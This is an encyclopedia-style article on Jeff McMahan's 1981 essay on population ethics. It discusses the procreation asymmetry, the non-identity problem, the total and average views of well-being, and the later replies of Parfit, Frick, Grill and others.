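# Jeff McMahan's "Problems of Population Theory" (1981): the procreation asymmetry and the total and average views

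## McMahan's 1981 essay and the debate it entered

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. A couple faces such a choice when they consider having a child, and a government faces one whenever a policy changes the size of a later generation. Jeff McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory*, an early essay on the subject, appeared as a review essay in the journal *Ethics* in October 1981 (pages 96 to 127), when he was a 27-year-old doctoral student at Cambridge. It is the first article listed in his *Curriculum Vitæ* (2021), followed by several decades of work on killing, war and self-defence. He became White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford in 2014.

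The book under review was Sikora and Barry's *Obligations to Future Generations* (1978), which collected eleven essays, ten of them new, in two parts. Contributors to the first and larger part discuss whether the preservation of mankind has value in itself. Those in the second take the existence and size of future generations as settled and discuss what the living owe them. The standard moral theories gave odd results when philosophers extended them to people not yet born. Utilitarianism, the view that we ought to produce as much well-being as possible, seemed to recommend almost unlimited population growth. Contract theories of morality presuppose some reciprocity between the parties, but future people can do nothing to us or for us. Rights were also hard to apply, since it is unclear how someone whose existence depends on our choice could have a right that bears on that choice.

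McMahan thought the collection more valuable for the problems it exposed than for its answers, and he found most of the contributors too optimistic about having solved anything. He dealt with six of the essays in about a page. He thought Barry's was the best argued. Barry attacked the argument that justice applies only between rough equals, that future people are not our equals because they cannot harm us, and that justice therefore does not apply to them. Barry rejected the first premise, and McMahan agreed and saw little to add. He was less satisfied with Gregory Kavka, who compared having children with making promises. Someone who has already made one promise, and can keep only one, should not make another, and Kavka argued that we likewise should not add people at the expense of those already here. But Kavka also held that there is value in creating extra happy people, and McMahan pointed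 out that the comparison then fails, since nobody supposes there is a comparable reason to make extra promises.

McMahan examined the other five essays closely. Thomas Schwartz denied that we have an obligation to protect the quality of life in the distant future. Jan Narveson and Jonathan Bennett each defended the common belief that a child's expected misery is a strong reason not to have it, while its expected happiness is no reason to have it. McMahan called this belief "the Asymmetry", and *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* is among the later works that credit him with the name. L. W. Sumner and R. I. Sikora wrote on whether the total or the average well-being of a population matters.

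### Totals and averages

In this literature, a life worth living is one in which the good outweighs the bad for the person who lives it. McMahan called a life in which the bad outweighs the good "worth not living". The zero point between them is a life that is neither preferable to nor worse than no life at all. The good and bad need not be pleasure and pain. As Sikora conceded, anyone who takes a broader view of what makes a life good can allow that an unhappy life might still be worth living.

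On the Total View, the better population is the one with the greater sum of well-being, and on the Average View it is the one with the higher well-being per person. Because an average is a total divided by the number of people, the two views rank outcomes the same way when the same number of people exist in each, but their rankings can differ when the numbers differ. Suppose outcome A contains 1,000 people, each at a well-being level of 10, and outcome B contains 2,000 people, each at level 6. B is better on the Total View because its total is higher (12,000 against 10,000), while A is better on the Average View because its average is higher (10 against 6). In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) described a similar choice between two rates of population growth. He explained how the larger population can have the greater total by comparing it to two bottles that are each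 more than half full, which together hold more than one full bottle.

McMahan used "Total View" and "Average View" as names for versions of utilitarianism, so the Total View is also a view about how we should act. It then implies that a person who remains childless normally acts wrongly. It also implies that a larger population can be an improvement even if everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the smaller one. People who reject utilitarianism can still face the difficulty if they give some weight to the sum of well-being and also believe in rights, fairness or special duties. They have to say how that weight applies when the number of people is not fixed.

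### The non-identity problem

One way to avoid these implications is to judge acts by how they affect particular people. If an act is bad only when it makes someone worse off, then a couple who have no children have done nothing bad to the child they might have had, because there is no such child. Narveson had proposed a utilitarianism of this "person-affecting" kind. The most serious objection to it, from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns who the affected people are. McMahan, following Parfit, called it "the Identity Problem"; philosophers now usually call it the non-identity problem.

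Parfit used two cases in a 1976 paper (Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*). In the first, a woman who wants to become pregnant learns that she has a temporary illness and that any child she conceives now will have a disability. If she waits two months, she will conceive a child without it. She does not wait. Her child has a life worth living, and he would not have been better off if she had waited, because she would then have had a different child. In the second case, a woman plans to conceive in a few months, and her child will have a disability unless she has treatment now. The treatment would not change the date of conception, so if she refuses it, she makes her child worse off than he would have been. Each woman knowingly has a child with a disability when she could have had a child without one. Yet on a person-affecting principle, the second woman acts wrongly, while there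 is no objection to the first woman's choice as far as her child is concerned.

The step from one family to a whole society goes as follows in McMahan's statement of the argument:

1. Who a person is depends in fact on when that person's parents conceived. Had they conceived at another time, they would have had another child.
2. A large social policy has small effects on a great many lives, and so shifts the timing of many conceptions.
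3. Some of the people born after the policy begins would therefore never have existed without it. After several generations it is likely that nobody alive would have existed without it.
4. Suppose the policy leaves those later people with much poorer lives than other people would have had under a different policy.
5. They still cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, since under any other policy they would not have existed.

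McMahan allowed one possible exception, for people whose lives are worse than no life at all. Everyone else falls under the conclusion.

The first step does not depend on a disputed theory of personal identity. Some philosophers hold that a person could only have come from the particular pair of cells he did, while others hold that he could have come from different cells if the resulting child were sufficiently like him. Parfit observed that both sides should agree about his case, because children conceived two months apart come from different cells and differ as much as ordinary siblings do. The third step is a prediction, and one could doubt how quickly the population would turn over. A slower turnover would make little difference, because the argument holds for each person who owes their existence to the policy, however many there are.

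Parfit's example of such a policy raises the quality of life slightly for three generations, lowers it for the fourth, and lowers it a great deal for several after that. Nobody in the later generations is worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the people alive at the start gain. A person-affecting principle therefore implies that we should choose this policy, not just that we may. Parfit could accept that the distant future might deserve less weight than the present, but under this principle it gets no weight at all.

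A natural reply is that "her child would have been better off" may refer to whichever child the woman has, just as "children are taller now than they were a hundred years ago" does not mean that the same children have grown. Parfit agreed that a principle revised in this way is good guidance for the woman who could wait, but he thought it something of a cheat, because it treats a group of possible people as one actual person. The revision is also least helpful for population policies, where it is most needed, because different policies produce different numbers of people and it is then unclear which people to compare with which.

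Only Schwartz, among the writers in the 1978 collection, accepted the conclusion, and he built his essay on it. McMahan thought most readers would sooner give up Schwartz's premise that we cannot be required to adopt a policy unless we owe it to someone to do so. He noted that Schwartz had barely defended this premise.

### From Sidgwick to *Reasons and Persons*

The choice between the total and average views is much older than the problem of identity. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, set it out in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. Political economists of the school of Malthus often assumed that the ideal population was the one with the highest average happiness. Sidgwick answered that a consistent utilitarian should encourage population growth up to the point where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. In the example above, that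 means preferring B.

The debate in the form McMahan inherited began in the 1960s. Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) addressed the charge that utilitarians must accept a duty to have children who would be happy. He thought this duty might follow from the "greatest total happiness" formulation, but much less clearly from the utilitarianism of Bentham and Mill. His reason, according to the abstract, was that a calculation of utility presupposes the people whose happiness is in question. Half a century later, in *Population and Having Children Now*, he gave his main point as a slogan: utilitarians are committed to making people happy, not to making happy people. Simon Knutsson (2024) would choose the 1967 paper as the starting point of population ethics. The first replies to it disagreed with each other. Sprigge (1968) saw nothing odd in adding to happiness by adding happy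 people, while Vetter (1969) accepted that if only the child and its parents count, it is morally preferable to have no children.

John Rawls gave the Average View its best-known support in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil that hides their own place in it, and argued that they would prefer average to total utilitarianism if they had to choose between the two. He objected that, on the Total View, a population should keep growing however low the average falls, provided that it falls slowly enough. With the earlier figures, if each doubling of the population cuts the average by two-fifths, the average falls from 10 to 6 to 3.6 and on towards zero, while the total keeps rising, from 10,000 to 12,000 to 14,400 and so on. Parfit called roughly this result the "repugnant conclusion".

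Parfit had published little on the subject at this stage, but he had written a good deal, including a 1973 draft called "Overpopulation" and another called "Overpopulation, Part I". He often sent photocopies of long manuscripts to philosophers, including some he had never met, and asked for comments. His 1976 paper published the identity argument, which he used against both Narveson and Peter Singer. In 1977 Jonathan Glover suggested, in *Causing Death and Saving Lives*, that no number of extra worthwhile lives could make up for the loss of certain qualities of life, if the extra lives lacked them. By the time the Sikora and Barry collection came out in 1978, Sikora was defending the Total View against the repugnant conclusion and using Parfit's name for it.

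McMahan, who had taken a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford that year, began graduate work there in the autumn. In his memoir *Derek Parfit as I Knew Him*, he recalls attending Parfit's seminar in his first term. Glover, his first supervisor, soon saw that McMahan's questions were closer to Parfit's work than to his own and passed him on to Parfit, who officially supervised him until the summer of 1979. McMahan then moved to Cambridge for a studentship he could live on and took Bernard Williams as his supervisor, but he continued to meet Parfit regularly while Parfit was writing *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Shortly before the manuscript was due, McMahan and his wife spent a week at All Souls College helping to get it ready.

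The essay therefore appeared three years before Parfit's book, but Parfit had already influenced it. In its opening note McMahan calls himself "enormously indebted" to Parfit for help with the paper. He cites Parfit's unpublished drafts in five footnotes, spread over five of the ten sections. From them he takes the identity problem, the two ways of understanding "worse for people", a repair to the Average View and the most troubling argument for the repugnant conclusion. He also notes that the paragraph ending his long discussion of Narveson summarises some of Parfit's main conclusions. A reader in 1981 who had not seen the drafts would have met much of this material for the first time in McMahan's review. McMahan may also have influenced Parfit. He reports that Parfit credited him in print with a few points that probably came up in conversation, and which he cannot now confidently claim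 as his own.

In the opening note to his 1986 paper, Parfit thanks McMahan for help and recommends the 1978 collection and McMahan's "long review" of it for further reading. The first half of Parfit's paper condenses a longer discussion in *Reasons and Persons*.

In the same year, McMahan completed his Cambridge doctorate with a dissertation also called "Problems of Population Theory", so the essay and the dissertation are easy to confuse in citations. He began the dissertation at Oxford and finished it under Williams, and he thinks it may have been the first written wholly on population ethics. The 1981 text is the review essay in *Ethics*, in which McMahan named the Asymmetry (page 100).

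## Whether there is a moral reason to create happy people

McMahan defined the Asymmetry as a pair of claims. If a person's life would be worse than no life at all, that is "a strong moral reason for not bringing him into existence". If the life would be worth living, that provides "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason for bringing him into existence". The bracketed words allow for the view that a child's prospective happiness gives a weak reason to have the child, rather than none, and enough weak reasons might add up to a strong one. McMahan omitted the bracketed words when he restated the Asymmetry nine pages later. In 2009 he called the view that allows a weak reason the Weak Asymmetry, and "the Asymmetry" now usually refers to the stricter view.

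McMahan said in 1981 that the Asymmetry accords with common sense. He attacked the arguments that philosophers had offered for it, but he did not claim that it is false. If those arguments fail, the belief lacks support, but someone may still find a better argument.

### Narveson's principles and Bennett's rule

Narveson's utilitarianism counts only effects on people for better or worse, a limit that McMahan called the person-affecting restriction. The version in the 1978 collection comes down to three principles:

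1. We should not add people at the expense of those who will exist anyway, even if the total of well-being would rise.
2. We should add people if the benefit to everyone except the newcomer exceeds the cost to everyone including the newcomer, and no alternative that adds nobody does better.
3. Within these limits the parents may decide, but if they can choose which child to have, they should have the happier one, other things being equal.

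Principle 2 is meant to contain the Asymmetry, since a new person's misery counts as a cost but their happiness does not count as a benefit. Suppose a child would bring other people 10 units of benefit and cost them 4. If the child would be happy, the total benefit is 10 and the total cost is 4, however happy the child would be. If the child's life would contain a net 50 units of misery, the total cost rises to 54, and the parents should not have the child.

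But Narveson also held that coming into existence can neither benefit nor harm anyone. If so, the 50 units cannot count as a harm to the newcomer. The theory then explains why there is no reason to have a happy child, but it gives no reason against having a miserable one. Narveson could say that the misery simply makes the world worse, but he would then give up the person-affecting restriction.

If conception can benefit or harm the person conceived, "worse for people" has two readings. On the narrow version of the restriction, an act is worse for people only if there is or will be someone for whom it is worse. On the broad version, an act is worse for people if another act would have been better for people, including people whom the other act would have created. The narrow version explains the whole Asymmetry, because conceiving a miserable child is worse for someone who will exist, while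 failing to conceive a happy child is not. McMahan suspected that Narveson was already relying on something like the narrow version. Narveson denied a duty to have a happy child on the ground that the child will not be worse off if we do not have it, "because it won't be at all".

However, the narrow version cannot support principle 3. If the woman who could have a healthier child by waiting two months does not wait, neither child can complain, because the child she has would not otherwise have existed and the healthier child never exists. Narveson replied that one person is worse off than another might have been. McMahan could not see why that comparison should matter in Narveson's theory, which is about whether an act makes someone worse off.

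Principle 3 is also incomplete. Planners might have to choose between two policies that would create different groups of people, one larger with more total happiness and the other smaller with more happiness per person. Under Principle 3, they should choose the happier group, but the principle doesn't specify which group that is. Narveson could not appeal to the average, because he had accepted an objection of Parfit's to the Average View.

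Bennett tried to derive the Asymmetry from a rule about obligation. Whether we must do something, he proposed, depends only on the well-being of the people who would exist if we did not do it. Take a couple who could have a happy child. If they do not have it, it will not exist, so its happiness cannot oblige them to have it. Now take a couple who could refrain from having a miserable child. If they do not refrain, the child will exist, so its misery can oblige them to refrain. (The rule might seem to ignore the victim when we ask whether we must refrain from killing, but McMahan pointed out that Bennett can take "exist" to mean "exist at some time".)

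Bennett's main argument for the rule was that it is harmless. McMahan answered that the rule has the same structure as the narrow version and faces the same objections. If the woman does not wait, the child who exists has a life worth living, and nothing about his well-being obliges her to wait. The rule excludes the well-being of the healthier child she would have had by waiting.

Bennett also argued that it makes no sense to speak of the well-being of a person who never exists. He accused philosophers who favour creating happy people of deploring "the situation where some happiness lacks a person". McMahan replied that the same accusation applies when we applaud a couple's decision not to have a miserable child, because we are welcoming a situation in which some misery lacks a person. If that is nonsense, we could condemn creating a miserable child only after it had happened, yet Bennett's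 rule forbids it beforehand. This objection removes one argument for the rule. The case of the woman who could wait is more damaging, because it counts against any view that requires a complainant.

### From the broad version to the Total View

The broad version handles the woman's case easily. Waiting would have been better for people, counting the child she would then have had, so not waiting was worse for people. But a utilitarian who adopts the broad version seems to end up with the Total View, which Narveson had set out to avoid. The argument assumes that conception can benefit or harm a person, and that the size of the benefit or harm equals the balance of good over bad in the person's whole life. Suppose a child would have a lifetime balance of 50 and would reduce other people's well-being by 20. If both premises are true, having the child produces a net benefit to people of 30 and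 raises total well-being by the same amount. The two figures match in every other case too, so the broad version and the Total View always rank acts alike, though for different reasons.

Narveson denied that conception can be a benefit because it does not happen to someone who already exists, so we can't say that the person is better off than he would have been without it. McMahan considered two replies. One is that people are sometimes glad or sorry that they were born, which suggests that an actual person can regard his own non-existence as an alternative that would have been worse, or better, for him. But this leads to a paradox. If we create him, it is true that not creating him would have been worse for him, but if we do not create him, this is not true. McMahan called this line of argument "both obscure and inconclusive".

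McMahan preferred to drop the assumption that benefits require a comparison. On this view, existence can be a noncomparative benefit, good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for him. A miserable life is likewise a noncomparative harm. Narveson worried that such a view has to assign a level of well-being, namely zero, to someone who does not exist. McMahan replied that the zero means only that there was no well-being, good or bad, before the life began, and does not describe anybody's condition. He wrote of Narveson's claim that conception cannot benefit or harm, "I do not pretend, however, to have shown that this claim ...".

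Sumner had argued against the premise about size, and Narveson agreed with him. Conception is necessary for all the happiness in a person's life, but so are many other things, such as the parents' efforts. Sumner compared conception to one vote in an election where a candidate needs 100 votes and gets exactly 100. It would be absurd to credit each vote with the whole benefit of the victory. Each deserves a hundredth of the credit, and conception likewise deserves only a fraction of the credit for the person's happiness.

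McMahan replied that taking away one necessary vote does not leave 99 per cent of the result, because the candidate is then not elected at all. Likewise, without conception the whole life is lost. Sumner's method of dividing credit works when 100 people each give a dollar to charity, because the other 99 dollars keep their value if one donor drops out. It fails when every contribution is indispensable. It can also give the wrong advice, as McMahan showed by adapting an example of Sikora's. Suppose we could either conceive a child with a lifetime balance of 100 or give an existing person 20 units of benefit, at the same cost. If conception gets a tenth of the credit, the choice is between 10 and 20, so someone who wants to produce the most benefit should help the existing person. Yet having the child would have produced 80 more units of benefit.

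After rejecting fractional credit, McMahan accepted the full lifetime balance "if only by default". In its favour, he added that if a child's life would be wretched, the harm we prevent by not conceiving him is all the misery in that life. He therefore defended both premises tentatively, and was more tentative about the claim that conception can be a benefit at all. He also said that his conclusions do not force anyone to accept the Total View, since one could still hold the Average View, for example. They do make it harder for someone who judges acts by their consequences to explain why happy lives should count for nothing.

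### Goods that cancel bads

McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, was more definite about noncomparative benefit. He held that being caused to exist with a life worth living is good for a person but not better for him than never existing, because there is nobody for whom never existing could be worse. He had also come to think that a reason to create someone, or not to, must be impersonal. While a couple are deciding, there is no child for whose sake they could act, whether the child would be happy or miserable. A defender of the Asymmetry therefore cannot say that we avoid creating miserable people for their own sake but would be creating happy people only for the sake of the world.

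The paper's main addition concerned the role of the good things in a life. Every life contains some suffering. If the bad things in a possible child's life count against having the child and the good things count for nothing, there is a moral presumption against having any child, however happy, and parents can overcome it only by pointing to the interests of other people. Most people who accept the Asymmetry do not believe this, so they must think that goods can cancel bads in the same life. McMahan called this the canceling function of goods and distinguished it from their reason-giving function. Suppose a life would contain 70 units of good and 30 of bad. According to the Asymmetry, 30 units of good cancel the bad, and the remaining 40 provide no reason to create the life. If the figures are reversed, the remaining 40 units of bad do provide a reason not to create it.

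McMahan found this "strikingly ad hoc" and did not know how to justify it. He thought nobody had tried to, partly because nobody had asked for a justification. He had come close to asking for one in a 1981 footnote, where he suggested that if a child's happiness can counterbalance its suffering, the happiness should also count in favour of conceiving the child. One could restore consistency by denying that goods cancel bads in decisions about whom to create, but that leads to antinatalism, the view that having children is generally wrong. David Benatar defends antinatalism, though he denies that his argument depends on impersonal value.

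McMahan then tried to find support for the Asymmetry in ordinary morality. Most people think the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give someone an equivalent benefit. If creating a miserable person is a kind of harming, and not creating a happy person is a kind of failing to benefit, the same difference should hold for procreation. But ordinary morality also recognises a reason to benefit people, so this difference supports only the Weak Asymmetry, on which there is a reason to create a happy person that is weaker than the reason not to create an equally miserable one.

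If we treat goods and bads alike, we get what McMahan called the Symmetry Argument, which he had first given in his dissertation:

1. Creating a miserable person is bad for him, though never existing would not have been better for him.
2. We have an impersonal reason not to do things that are bad for someone in this noncomparative way.
3. We therefore have a reason not to create miserable people.
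4. Creating a happy person is good for him, though never existing would not have been worse for him.
5. We also have an impersonal reason, of the same strength, to do things that are good for someone, to an equal degree, in this noncomparative way.
6. We therefore have a reason to create happy people.

Anyone who explains the reason against creating miserable people by steps 1 and 2 will find it hard to reject steps 4 and 5. McMahan nevertheless thought that we must resist the argument because of what seems to follow from it. A whole life usually contains more good than the remainder of a life already under way, so from an impersonal point of view, the reason to create a happy person would usually be stronger than the reason to save one. This consequence depends on the words "of the same strength" in step 5, which the conclusion in step 6 does not need. The Weak Asymmetry drops those words,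 but it still seems to imply that the reason to create some number of happy people would outweigh the reason to save an existing person's life. McMahan found this very difficult to believe. He ended the paper undecided, suspecting that only the Asymmetry fits our strongest intuitions and doubting that anyone would find a convincing defence of it.

In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) rejected the claim that the prospect of a life worth living is not in itself a reason to create someone. He was commenting on the philosopher Christopher Belshaw, who had followed the Asymmetry to an antinatalist conclusion. Belshaw (2024) summarizes his own argument in *A Response to McMahan*, saying that the bad parts of a life give reasons against starting it but the good parts give no reasons for starting it. McMahan said that he could not argue for his view in the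 comment, and referred to an unpublished paper.

McMahan ranks four moral reasons by strength. The strongest is the reason not to inflict a harm that makes someone worse off. The reason not to inflict an equivalent harm by creating someone is as strong or nearly as strong. The reason to give an equivalent benefit to someone who will exist anyway is weaker, and the reason to give such a benefit by creating someone is the weakest. On this view, benefits matter much more when someone would be worse off without them, while suffering matters about equally whether or not the sufferer would otherwise have existed.

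This ranking provides a reason to have the happier of two different children, because that child's life would contain more good. McMahan's example is a woman who could avoid having a child with almost no sense of smell by taking medication for six weeks before conceiving. Most people who accept both this reason and a reason to have a happy child rather than none think the first is stronger. McMahan admitted that his view suggests the opposite, because having no child produces none of the good.

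He also admitted that the view may lead to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls a Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose that harms count double. A life with 15 units of good and 10 of bad is worth living, but its weighted balance is 15 minus 20, or −5, so there is a reason not to create it. A hundred such lives total −500. A miserable life with 10 units of good and 50 of bad has a weighted balance of −90. It would then be worse to create the hundred people with lives worth living than to create the one person whose life is not. The problem arises because goods count for less even when they cancel bads in the same life. If they cancelled bads at full weight, and we discounted only the surplus, there would be a weak reason to create each of the hundred lives. In the 2009 paper, however, McMahan had thought that goods probably do cancel bads at a discount. He says that one can argue that his view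 avoids the conclusion, but he leaves those arguments to another work.

### Conditional reasons

Defenders of the Asymmetry have to explain why goods cancel bads without providing reasons to create people, and why the woman should wait. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, argued that philosophers had failed to explain both the Asymmetry and the woman's case because they treated well-being as something to promote. On his view, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and he compared procreation to promising. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, and so a reason not to make promises we cannot keep, but we have no reason to make extra promises in order to keep them. Similarly, we have a reason not to create people whose lives will go badly, but no reason to create people so that their lives can go well.

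McMahan's objection to Kavka, who also compared procreation to promising, does not apply to Frick because Frick, unlike Kavka, denies that adding happy people makes the world better. The comparison also suggests an answer to the question about canceling, namely that the goods in a life help to make it one we may create, just as being able to keep a promise makes it one we may give. But many people think happiness is something we want more of for its own sake, and keeping promises does not seem to be, so they will doubt that the two cases are alike. Aaron (2022) rejected Frick's further argument that, because we act benevolently for the sake of people, there can be no reason to create them.

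A year later, Aaron (2023) offered his own defence of the asymmetry in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*. He holds that there are moral reasons to prevent what is bad for people but none to promote what is good for them, and that it is bad for a person if their life falls short of what a human life could be. Suppose we can create someone who will live happily for thirty years, or a different person who will live happily for seventy. The shorter life leaves more potential unfulfilled, so there is a reason to create the person with the longer life instead. Since the standard is what humans in general can achieve, it does not matter that the two people are different. The theory has to rely more heavily on canceling, because every human life falls short to some degree.

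In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that only permit it. The happiness in a possible life can make it permissible to create that life, but cannot make it required. This is close to McMahan's distinction between canceling and giving reasons, but Pummer builds a theory on it. Pummer thinks we can be required to create one person rather than another when the person we create would suffer less. That requirement does not obviously cover the child with almost no sense of smell, whose life differs from the alternative only in containing less good.

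Another possible defence of the Asymmetry is that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, while a happy life is not better. Lohmar (2026) argues in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically* that no natural account of what makes such comparisons true can support this difference. Adelstein argues in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* that we can have a reason to take a series of actions whose combined effect is just to create a happy person, and that we must then have some reason to create such a person in one step.

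### What people believe

McMahan still thinks that most people, or at least most secular people in the West, accept the Asymmetry. Some of our practices support him. Frick quotes John Broome's observation that when we judge the value of safer roads, we ignore the well-being of all the descendants that the people saved will have. Broome spent years arguing against the intuition and still finds it attractive. But Richard Yetter Chappell argued in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2017) that the Asymmetry loses its appeal on reflection, and that common sense contains only similar-looking beliefs, which follow from more general principles.

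Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 157 people in the United States to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and then to imagine adding one person who was either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. The average rating was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one, so on average participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy person was bad. Another experiment, with 369 people, found the same pattern for both an empty world and a world of ten billion.

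These results count against the idea that ordinary people see no value in an extra happy life. But participants judged whether the world would be better, while McMahan's Asymmetry is about whether anyone has a reason to act. An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, came closer to that question by asking about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought the child's future happiness and suffering were both morally relevant to the decision, and only 15 per cent thought the suffering alone was. Someone can think both are relevant and still give suffering more weight, so the answers are compatible with the Weak Asymmetry.

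In the experiments with 157 and 369 people, Caviola and colleagues also made the happy newcomer extremely happy and the unhappy one extremely unhappy, so the ratings don't cover milder happiness and suffering. In other experiments in the paper, participants wanted more happy than unhappy people in an existing population before they would call it good on balance. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study for the research-review organisation The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in the symmetrical result. He expected people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose, and thought they might hold the Asymmetry more strongly where it would help them avoid the repugnant conclusion.

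## Whether more people or better-off people make a better population

Anyone who thinks that happy lives add to the value of a population has to decide how to weigh the number of people against the quality of each life. The Total and Average Views give opposite answers. Sumner presented his essay as a defence of the Total View but spent it attacking the Average View. He reasoned that philosophers had devised the Average View because it seemed to deal better with population, so its failure there would indirectly support the Total View. McMahan rejected two of Sumner's three arguments but rejected the Average View for a reason of his own.

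### Sumner's case against averages

Sumner changed some features of the choice imagined in Rawls's veil of ignorance argument, and so derived the Total View from it as well as the Average View. McMahan agreed that the argument therefore did not favor either view, though he thought both derivations relied on implausible assumptions.

Sumner also accused the Average View of an arbitrary preference for people who already exist. Suppose we can produce some amount of well-being either by making Smith, who is alive, happier or by creating a new person, Jones. On the Average View we should help Smith, because creating Jones would divide the same total among more people. Sumner objected that well-being is equally real whenever it occurs. But McMahan pointed out that if we help Smith, Jones never exists, so we have not discounted anyone's well-being because of when they live.

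The remaining argument, a common one, was that the Average View would require us to keep killing people who are below average. Suppose three people would have lifetime levels of 10, 8 and 3, an average of 7. If we kill the third and count only the survivors, the average rises to 9. The person at 8 is then below average, and killing him raises the average to 10. Parfit had answered this in his 1973 draft by asking why only the survivors should matter. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, killing someone does not remove him from it. If being killed lowers the third person's lifetime level from 3 to 1, the average falls from 7 to about 6.3.

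McMahan found this reply convincing. It assumes that we add up the good and bad within each life and average only across people. He thought it would be unacceptable to average within lives too, because it would then be better for a person to die now whenever the rest of his life would be slightly less good than the part he had already lived.

### How the verdict depends on the base

Nobody can calculate the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, since we do not know how many people that is or how well off they are. McMahan therefore considered two simpler versions. One averages over everyone, living or dead, whose well-being we have reliable information about. The other counts only the living among them, because we cannot affect the dead. He showed that the two versions can give conflicting results.

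Suppose we have information about 10,000 living people and a million people from the recent past, all at level 1. We can add either 100,000 people at level 5 or 1,000 people at level 50, without affecting anyone else. The table gives the average level after each addition, which depends on the base, the set of people we average over.

| Base | Add 100,000 people at level 5 | Add 1,000 people at level 50 |
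|---|---|---|
| 1,010,000 people at level 1 | 1.36 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 people at level 1 | 4.64 | 5.45 |

If we include the dead, we should add the larger group, and if we leave them out, we should add the smaller and happier one. A formula explains the reversal. When we add n people at level w to a base of N people at level b, the new average is

b + n(w − b)/(N + n).

The average rises by the newcomers' combined surplus over the base level, n(w − b), divided by the size of the resulting population. The surplus is 400,000 for the larger group and 49,000 for the smaller. With the large base, the resulting populations are nearly equal, at 1,110,000 and 1,011,000, so the larger group raises the average more. With the small base, they are 110,000 and 11,000. The larger group's surplus is about eight times as large but is divided by a population ten times as large, so the smaller group raises the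 average more. The two groups raise the average equally when the base contains about 12,800 people.

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) proved a general result of this kind. As the base grows, the Average View comes to rank additions as critical-level utilitarianism does, by adding up the amounts by which lives exceed or fall short of a fixed level, in this case the average of the base. With a large enough base, the Average View therefore ranks additions by a sum, even though it appeals to people who think that numbers should not matter.

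McMahan concluded instead that both simpler versions make the right choice depend on what we happen to know. Planners who knew only about the living would add the 1,000 happier people, but would have to reverse their decision if they then discovered records of the million dead. The simpler versions could serve as rough substitutes for the average over everyone who ever lives, but they would be worth having only if that average gave plausible answers.

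### The Stone Age and ancient Egypt

The formula implies that one extra person raises the average only if his level is above that of the base. If the base includes everyone who ever lives, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. McMahan could not see why this should be relevant. He granted that someone who cares about equality might compare the child with its contemporaries, but he saw little reason to care about inequality between us and people who died thousands of years ago.

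Parfit made the same objection in *Reasons and Persons*, using the ancient Egyptians as his example. Philosophers now often call it the Egyptology objection. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) credit it to McMahan in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*.

A defender of averages could count only people who live after the choice, but Tarsney and Thomas describe two agents who both follow this rule and reach an outcome neither wants. The earlier agent can create one person at level 0, who will die before the later agent chooses, or one person at −1, who will live past that choice. The later agent can then add three people at level 5 or one at level 6. If the earlier agent creates the person at 0, the later agent will add the one person at 6, and the earlier agent's average will be 3. If the earlier agent creates the person at −1, the later agent will add the three people at 5, and the earlier agent's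 average will be 3.5. The earlier agent therefore creates the person at −1. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for the earlier agent and 5 for the later one.

Grill's *The Sum of Averages* (2023) proposes another solution, which is to average the lifetime well-being of the people born in each year and then add up the yearly averages. How well the ancient Egyptians lived then makes no difference to the value of having a child today, and a long future with good lives is better than a short one. Grill assigns each life to its year of birth because, if we used the year of death, dying earlier could raise the sum even though it made the person's life worse.

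Tarsney and colleagues replied that contemporaries can be just as irrelevant. On Grill's view, the value of a child born in ancient Mesoamerica depends on how well off the Egyptians of the time were, although neither society could have known about the other. Their more serious objection compares two outcomes for the same three people. In the first outcome, two of them are born in the first period, at levels 21 and 31, and the third is born in the second period, at level 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. In the second outcome, the person at 21 is born in the second period instead, and everyone is one unit worse off. The first period then has one person at 30, and the second has two people at 20 and 10, whose average is 15. The sum of the averages rises to 45, so Grill's view ranks the second outcome higher, although everyone is worse off in it.

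Grill had already limited the view to future people with lives worth living, because it seemed implausible that the value of an existing person's well-being depends on how other people are doing. The example still applies to this limited view, because all three lives are worth living and can be in the future.

Average views also lead to a Sadistic Conclusion, the difficulty that McMahan's later view may face. Tarsney and colleagues start with ten people at level 10. Adding one person at level −1 lowers the average to 9, but adding two people at level 1 lowers it to 8.5. Grill's view gives the same result when the ten people were all born in the same year.

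### The repugnant conclusion

The Total View avoids these problems because it holds that a life adds the same amount to a population's value whoever else exists. Its main difficulty is that it implies the repugnant conclusion, which says that for any finite population with a very high quality of life, some vastly larger population would be better, even though each life in it is only just worth living. For example, slightly more than a trillion people at level 1 have a greater total than ten billion people at level 100. Parfit asked readers to imagine lives in the larger population that are painless but drab, with nothing good in them except "muzak and potatoes".

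Adding up yearly averages does not avoid the difficulty. By Grill's own figures, a population that lasts five million years at level 1,000, perhaps the best life possible, would have no more value than one that lasts five billion years at level 1.

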